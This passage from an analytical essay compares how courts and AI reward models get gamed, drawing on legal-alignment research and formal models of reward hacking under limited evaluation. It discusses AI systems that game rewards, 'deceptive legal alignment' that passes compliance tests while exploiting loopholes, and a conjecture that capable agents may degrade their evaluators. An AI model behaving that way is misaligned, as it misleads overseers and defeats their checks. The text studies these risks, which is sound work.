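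Appeals make courts harder to game when the losing party can get one, but most cases settle first. If developers learn from an outside test that a policy has gamed its reward model, they can discard the policy and start again from an earlier copy. An appeals court can order a new trial, but it can't undo the settlements that other defendants accepted because they feared the same judge. In this respect, courts are easier to game than reward models if the outside test is sound.

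Legislatures can make courts harder to game by limiting which courts a plaintiff can choose. Caputo notes that Congress can also pass a law to overturn a court's reading of a statute. But legislation is slow, and the companies it affects can influence it. Kolt and colleagues use the term "legal endogeneity" for cases in which those the law is meant to control end up controlling it. Delaware's amendments show how companies can influence legislation, since the legislature restricted the state's own judges after companies began to leave.

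Developers can close a loophole without asking a legislature. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists repeated fixes to the reward and the training environment among the usual responses to gaming. Lawmakers may be able to catch up by looking for loopholes in advance. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), researchers had models search old versions of real regulations for exploits, then checked whether the exploits matched loopholes that later amendments closed. A regulator could run the same search before adopting a rule, but companies could run it too.

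The cost of each attempt protects courts more than it protects reward models. At a rate of one exploit in 9,200 answers, a policy that writes 100,000 answers would produce about eleven. A law firm that filed 100 suits a year and found tricks at the same rate would take about 92 years to find one. Lawyers don't search at random, so the real gap is smaller, but each failed suit still costs money and may create an unfavourable precedent. However, a judge also learns slowly because she sees few examples of any one trick.

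AI may erode this protection. A lawyer can already test many drafts of an argument on a language model before filing. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI system told to make as much profit as the law allows would find new legal tricks, some too complex for people to notice. It concludes that penalties alone will surely fail to prevent this, because nobody can punish a trick that nobody detects.

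Finally, courts have no agreed true score like the one Gao and colleagues could fix in advance. Caputo observes that philosophers have never settled what justice means. The lack of such a score makes courts easier to game, because a judge who has drifted towards the plaintiffs who choose her can sincerely believe she is right, and critics can't easily prove otherwise. Reward models have the same problem when the task is a counselling conversation, but less so when a program can check the answer.

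Researchers can still measure disagreement when there is no true score. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapted 56 rules from the published principles for the AI model Claude and measured how much five model interpreters disagreed about them. For the five most disputed rules, it then tested 12 interpretive strategies based on legal methods against a baseline with no guidance. If such guidance makes evaluators agree more, a party gains less by choosing among them. But evaluators can agree and still be wrong, because judges can share a bias and the reward models in an ensemble can share an error.

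### What work on legal alignment says about gaming

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that mistakes in a reward are routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that no contract can cover every event. They imagine paying a worker for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she expects a court or her community to hold her responsible if she breaks it. A robot with the same reward would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want to build AI systems that can predict such judgments and treat them as part of the reward.

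They regard gaming as a normal result of any difference between the stated reward and what people want. They take one suggestion from the economics of employment. Paying teachers for test scores can draw effort away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a weaker reward for scores may produce better teaching. Similarly, developers might get better results by rewarding an easily measured quality less.

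However, their account of contracts depends on a gap-filling process that both sides "can expect to be neutral". Forum shopping undermines that expectation. If the worker could choose the court that decides who pays for the vase, she would have less reason to walk around it. An AI system that learns to predict what courts will punish could also learn which courts are lenient, so their proposal needs some protection against forum shopping.

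Kolt and colleagues discuss gaming more directly, warning that developers who train systems to do well on tests of legal compliance may end up with "deceptive legal alignment", in which a system passes the tests but breaks the law or exploits loopholes in ways that are hard to detect. They add that exploiting loopholes would resemble what lawyers routinely do for their clients. That comparison offers only limited reassurance, because a lawyer usually faces an opponent and spends money on each attempt, while an AI system may be able to search for loopholes at little expense and without an opponent.

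Their main remedy is to have people look for failures that the standard tests miss. They also suggest using AI to find and repair loopholes in existing law, and designing systems that follow a law's purpose as well as its wording. One such system would accept the law as a standard for its own conduct instead of merely avoiding penalties. *Superintelligence and Law* calls that "a tall order", partly because AI agents tend to game whatever measure researchers use to check for it.

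Caputo compares the AI model to a judge rather than a litigant, and mentions reward hacking only briefly, as a weakness of training on human feedback. He is mainly concerned with limiting a decision-maker's discretion. An instruction to do what is good for humanity leaves the model to decide what that means, so he proposes adding examples of how people would apply each principle. A language model would generate varied cases, and members of the public would decide them.

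Generating cases with a language model could guard against selective settlement, because no company could pay to remove the cases it expected to lose. Caputo doesn't present it as a defence of this kind. Whoever controls the model could still cause a similar problem by leaving out awkward cases.

### The sceptical argument

The strong relocation claim, that adaptation leaves the total amount of gaming unchanged, needs four premises:

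1. Every evaluator misses some of what matters.
2. Whoever is under evaluation responds to what the evaluator rewards.
3. When an evaluator corrects one flaw, another is available to exploit at about the same cost.
4. Exploiting the new flaw pays about as well as exploiting the old one did.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use premises 1 and 2 to prove that an agent with limited resources will put too little effort into the qualities its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever training method the developers use. They also note that each fix tends to lead to new gaming elsewhere, and compare this to regulatory arbitrage in financial markets.

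But their proof shows only that some distortion will remain. Suppose that ten qualities matter equally, that each one equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and that the agent gives the qualities outside the evaluation half as much weight as those inside it. If the evaluation covers five qualities, their total is about 5 percent below the best possible. If it covers nine, the loss is about 1 percent. Covering more qualities doesn't always help, though. Going from one quality to three increases the loss from 3.5 to 5.7 percent, because the agent takes effort away from the other seven.

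Wang and Huang expect coverage to get worse as AI agents use more tools, because tools can interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to check, ten tools involve 55 qualities and twenty involve 210. Developers who check five qualities per tool would cover 91 percent of them with ten tools but only 48 percent with twenty. Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents would stop gaming within the evaluation and start degrading the evaluator itself. If so, adaptation could increase the total harm, but they offer only a partial formal analysis of this.

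Premise 3 is weaker for courts than for reward models. A litigant who loses one advantage may have to pay for a new lawsuit, office or lawyer to find another, and a legislature can remove several options at once. The premise is more plausible in training, where a policy can easily try thousands of answers. But developers can also correct flaws faster than a legislature can, so the premise needs evidence even in training.

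Appeals, judges' published reasons and an opponent's replies mainly count against premise 4. A lawyer can still tailor her brief, but she gains less from tailoring it if the other side exposes the trick or an appeals court reverses the decision. An opponent also weakens premise 1 by pointing out what the judge has missed. The movement of patent filings between districts is evidence for premise 3 but not for premise 4, because filings don't show how well plaintiffs did.

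The lack of a true score makes premise 4 hard to test for courts, because nobody can measure the total amount of gaming before and after a reform. This doesn't refute any of the premises, but it means the sceptic's case can be neither proved nor refuted.

Even if premises 1 and 2 are true, an evaluator may be able to get good work on tasks the evaluator has never thought of. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, considers a developer who knows how the evaluator will score a model but not which tasks it will use. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list that leaves out something important, the developer may neglect it. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a private list, the developer does best by preparing for everything that might come up. Random assignment of judges gives lawyers a similar reason to write for more than one kind of judge.

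The protection weakens as the developer sees more of the tasks. Let N be the number of possible tasks, m the number the developer has seen, and B the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. If the developer starts with an accurate idea of which tasks matter, society's loss is at most 4Bm/(m + N). With 1,000 possible tasks and one revealed in each round, the limit after 20 rounds is about 0.08B. With five revealed per round, it is about 0.36B, but scores based on five tasks are much less noisy. Truong and colleagues prove that an evaluator can eventually overcome this problem if it keeps widening its list to correct the biases it discovers.

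This result applies to developers and litigants because they form expectations about how someone will judge them. In ordinary training, a policy responds only to the rewards it receives, so a task that the evaluator never uses provides no training signal, however likely the developers thought it was to be used.
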